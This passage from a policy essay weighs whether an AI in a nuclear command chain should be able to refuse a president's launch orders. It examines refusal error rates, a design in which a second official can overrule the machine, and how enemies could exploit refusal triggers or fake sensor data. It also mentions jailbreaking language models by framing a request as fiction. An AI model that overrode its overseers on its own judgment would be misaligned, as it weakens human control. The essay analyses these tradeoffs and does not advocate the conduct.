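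A machine at a command center could apply these steps to a false alarm. Its standing goal is to defend the country without starting a needless nuclear war. The president orders retaliation, and the machine infers that the president is responding to 200 incoming missiles. It finds that the satellites have detected no launches, so the order is based on a false belief. It tells the president, proposes waiting for radar, and refuses if the president insists. Unlike the legal test, this procedure covers the reason for the order as well as the target.

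An angry president is a much harder case, because the plan may match the president's wishes exactly. Mirsky recommends that research first assume that the agent and the people it works with share the same goals, and study fully cooperative settings such as guide robots before areas like law enforcement. A president who wants a reckless strike doesn't share a goal with a machine meant to prevent one. Mirsky also wants human designers to keep ultimate control. In a launch chain, this raises the question of whether the president can overrule the designers.

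Trust is another difficulty. Mirsky cites research suggesting that people's trust in robots under time pressure depends heavily on consistent performance, and warns that a counterintuitive refusal may damage trust even when it is right. A president who expected the machine to object too often might demand a way to bypass it, which would be Feaver's paradox of control at the top of the chain.

### Whether a machine might choose more humanely

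Hill and Gerras suggest, more radically, that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might make more compassionate choices than a person using an AI that only gives advice. The introduction to their essay connects this idea to nuclear weapons, but the essay itself does not.

Their evidence is indirect. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which decision-makers saw job applicants as less human, and less capable of complex thoughts and emotions, after learning that an algorithm had selected them. A commander who receives a list of targets from a machine might likewise think less about the people at those targets. This is a reason to worry about people who take advice from machines, but it doesn't show that machines would choose better on their own.

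Compassion could also favor an attack. Greg Weaver gives the example of a strike that kills millions of Russians to save far more Americans. A machine designed to minimize total deaths would recommend the strike if it accepted the forecast of lives saved, while a person might hesitate to kill so many people because of a prediction. The machine's recommendation would depend on the forecast and on whose lives its designers set it to count.

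Letting such a machine decide whether to launch would violate every commitment in the table above. Most of the possible benefit would remain if it only had the power to object, because it could still stop an attack out of concern for human life but could not start one.

### How machine refusal could fail

A machine that can refuse unsound orders will sometimes refuse justified ones. Suppose it blocks 60 percent of unsound orders and 5 percent of justified ones, and justified orders are five times as common. Out of 1,000 unsound orders and 5,000 justified ones, it would block 600 unsound orders and 250 justified ones. If it blocked 15 percent of justified orders, it would block 750 of them and do more harm than good, assuming each failure to retaliate is as bad as a wrongful launch. Current models refuse partly on the basis of wording, so they offer little reassurance that a machine's refusals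 would do more good than harm.

Supporters can answer that a president can repeat an order that a machine wrongly stopped, but no one can recall a missile launched by mistake. This argument is strong for submarines, which can wait, and weak for silos that enemy warheads will hit in ten minutes. It also works only if someone can overrule the machine, and if the president can do so alone, its refusal is only advice.

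A second official could hold the power to overrule the machine. An order would go through unless the machine objected, in which case it would need the official's consent. With the figures above, the machine would object to only 5 percent of justified orders. If the official were unreachable 10 percent of the time, 0.5 percent of justified orders would fail for that reason, compared with 10 percent if every order needed consent. If the official refused half of the unsound orders that the machine flagged, that would stop at least 30 percent of all unsound orders. The official might also refuse some justified orders, and would tend to trust the machine too much or too little, but this combination would stop far more unsound orders for each justified order that failed than either requiring consent for every order or letting the machine act alone.

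An enemy could learn what makes the machine refuse. If it refuses to strike near civilians, the enemy could move civilians next to its own missile bases or fake data that shows them there. If it refuses when sensors disagree, the enemy could blind one kind of sensor just before attacking. Mirsky describes a similar weakness in language models, whose users sometimes get around safety rules by presenting a harmful request as fiction. He also warns that someone could turn a system's ability to disobey against its safeguards, and therefore proposes a second layer of protection for the mechanism that lets it disobey.

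Enemies can deceive human officers too, but a trick that worked on one copy of a machine would probably work on all of them. Designers could reduce the danger by limiting the veto to first strikes, so that an attacker could not escape retaliation by triggering it. They could also base the veto on facts an enemy can't easily fake, such as whether the president had spoken to any advisers. Neither measure would help much with false alarms, where the machine has to decide whether an attack is real.

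The people who write the machine's rules would also gain a share of launch authority. An engineer who sets the acceptable number of civilian deaths at 100,000 instead of 1 million decides in advance which presidential orders the machine will refuse. Because the engineer is unelected, this veto would weaken civilian control, the third requirement in Feaver and Geers's trilemma. A president who could change the rules at will could remove the veto, but if nobody could change them, a mistake might remain in place when a launch order came.

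Voters did not choose officers either, yet officers already have a similar share of authority because any of them might refuse an order. Written rules would at least let elected representatives decide when a refusal is legitimate. Congress could set the limits by law and require a long delay before any change took effect, so a president could not remove them during a crisis. But a more open debate in Congress would teach an enemy more about how to trigger those limits.
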